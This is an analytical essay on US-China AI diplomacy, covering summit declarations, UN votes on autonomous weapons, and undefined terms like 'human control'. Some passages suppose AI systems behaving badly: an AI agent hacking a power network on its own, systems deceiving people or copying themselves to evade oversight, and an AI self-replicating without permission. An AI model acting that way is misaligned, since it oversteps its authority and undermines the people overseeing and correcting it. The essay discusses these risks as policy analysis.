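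Strategic rivalry explains the caution about going further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi said that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate than to compete. Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, and a country that is behind usually gains more from cooperation than the country that is ahead.

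The two names did not prevent an agreement, and so far both governments use them for the same technology. They could cause trouble if a later text imposed duties on "super intelligence", because an American official might apply the duties to every chatbot, while a Chinese official might apply them only to systems that don't exist yet.

A more immediate problem is that neither text defines "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

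Beliefs about machines could affect whether one government accepts another's explanation of an AI incident. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, and Washington used the channel to say that the agent had acted on its own. Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this. People who readily attribute agency to machines might find the explanation plausible, while people who see AI as a tool might assume that someone had given an order. Still, the officials' trust in Washington would probably matter more than their views of machines, because the same explanation would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack.

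### What the November meeting produced

In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a session.

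In one interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. These would be very different rules. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first, but might comply with the third if a human had ordered the battle to begin.

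Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement has a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi has reached similar understandings with two American presidents who disagreed about most other AI policy.

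### Who signed the summit declarations

Governments have also negotiated declarations at a series of international AI summits. The declarations are not binding, but they show which countries were willing to endorse the same text.

| Summit | United States | Britain | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
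| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that differing traditions need not prevent agreement about dangerous AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed it, including Brazil, Israel, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also signed, though we would expect them to have objected to the passage about control if people in East Asia were too comfortable with machines to worry about losing control of them.

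In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU approved a ministers' statement describing how an AI system might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign it. China had accepted similar concerns six months earlier, so a difference in worldview is unlikely to be why.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Neither government's objection concerned the nature of machines.

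More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including all five in the table. The summit's Sanskrit motto, which means welfare and happiness for all, didn't put off governments from other traditions. But the declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and its commitments were all voluntary, so signing it required very little of governments. More countries signed as the commitments became easier to accept, which is Wong's problem of thin agreement.

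### Votes on autonomous weapons

Military AI is a harder test because governments that accept limits may give up an advantage in war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that in 2018 countries including the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia opposed a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them. If Western anthropocentrism made people afraid of machines, Western governments should have been the most eager for a ban.

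The UN General Assembly has since voted on several resolutions about these weapons. The table covers votes in three successive Decembers.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 countries, including China, India, Israel, Poland and Türkiye |
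| 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7 countries, including China |

A country's region does not reliably predict how it voted. Japan and South Korea voted in favour all three times, as did Britain and Germany, while China abstained and North Korea never supported a resolution.

Religion doesn't seem to explain the 2023 votes much better. Seven of the 15 countries that voted against or abstained have Muslim majorities, but most Muslim-majority countries voted in favour, including Pakistan, which has long campaigned for a ban. Five of the seven may also have had military reasons for their votes. Mali, Niger and Syria had close military ties with Russia at the time, and Türkiye and Iran are major makers of military drones.

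Military interest is a better predictor, though still far from perfect. Four of the ten countries that spent the most on their armed forces in 2023 did not vote for the resolution: China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. The other six, including the United States, France and Japan, supported it. Of the other 157 countries that voted, 11 (7 per cent) did not vote in favour.

Two comparisons make the influence of security clearer. Austria and Poland are both historically Catholic, but Austria led the resolutions, while Poland, which borders Russia, abstained in 2024. The United States voted in favour under Biden and against under Trump, and its domestic AI policy also changed with the president.

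Governments also had procedural reasons. India and Russia argued that the subject belonged in the existing Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a treaty. A country with promising autonomous weapons has an obvious reason to prefer that arrangement.

The first resolution called only for a report on states' views and the second only for additional consultations, so a vote in favour doesn't prove that a country would accept a ban. Britain, for example, supported both but has opposed a new treaty.

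### What "human control" leaves undefined

Almost every government says humans must keep control of weapons. In 2019, the countries in the Geneva talks agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". They included the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, which rarely agree on military matters.

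People can agree on human control of weapons for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues have in mind. A Muslim can support it because people will answer to God for the killing they do. A Confucian can support it because the decision to kill belongs to people in certain roles, and a secular lawyer because courts can't punish software. Military commanders want weapons that follow orders, and they would want this even if they thought the weapons had souls, just as they expect obedience from soldiers.

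Governments mean different things by human control. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and doesn't require a person to approve each target. China has described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, have no human control throughout a mission and can't be stopped once started, so a weapon that people could stop would apparently be acceptable.

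Suppose an AI system proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them. The officer has 12 seconds per target, including the time to look at the picture. Another officer might send out a swarm of drones with orders to spend the next six hours attacking anything that resembles a tank. A human is involved in both cases, but neither officer has much chance to notice that a target is a school bus.

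For the phrase to restrict anything, a treaty would have to specify what the human must know, how much time they must have, which decisions need separate approval, and whether they must be able to call off an attack. Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because a software update can turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that doesn't.

Countries could disagree about each of these details even if they agreed about machine minds. A country with fast missiles aimed at it will want a shorter delay than one without, and a country that expects its enemy to jam its radio signals will want drones that can continue alone. Because the phrase is vague, they can all sign and postpone these arguments.

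### Where a disagreement about minds could matter

Beliefs about machines would be hardest to avoid in a treaty on what humans owe to AI, but governments have so far agreed on this too. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that says AI systems should not have legal personality. The members included Saudi Arabia, which had announced in 2017 that it had made the robot Sophia a citizen, but not the United States, which had left UNESCO. The agreement was easy to reach, though, because hardly anyone in 2021 thought existing AI had a serious claim to rights.

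The dispute over whaling suggests what might happen if such a claim became plausible. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Its original purpose was to conserve whales so that people could keep hunting them, but many opponents of whaling came to think that killing such intelligent animals was wrong even if whales were plentiful. Japan still regarded whales as a resource and left the commission in 2019.

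In the dispute over whaling, a disagreement about the moral standing of non-humans helped to break up an international arrangement. But the disagreement didn't divide East from West, because Norway hunts whales commercially, as Japan does. Belief in animal souls didn't protect the whales either, since Japanese whaling communities have traditionally held memorial services for the souls of the whales they killed.

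A similar split over AI could create practical problems. If one country let AI systems own property, other countries would have to decide whether to honour those systems' contracts. A company that had to shut down a system in one country might try to move it to another where it had a right to keep running.

Differing views could also affect a treaty on shutting down dangerous systems. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop any AI that copied itself without permission. If officials on one side thought the system might be able to suffer, they could object to deleting it but accept pausing it. The other side might insist on deletion, because anyone with the stored files could restart a paused system. Each could also suspect the other of pretending to care about the AI's welfare to keep a valuable weapon.

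The two governments could compromise without settling whether the system has a mind. They could encrypt the files and divide the key, so that neither could restart the system without the other's consent. Making sure that nobody had kept a secret copy would be harder, and they would face that problem even if they agreed about what the system was.
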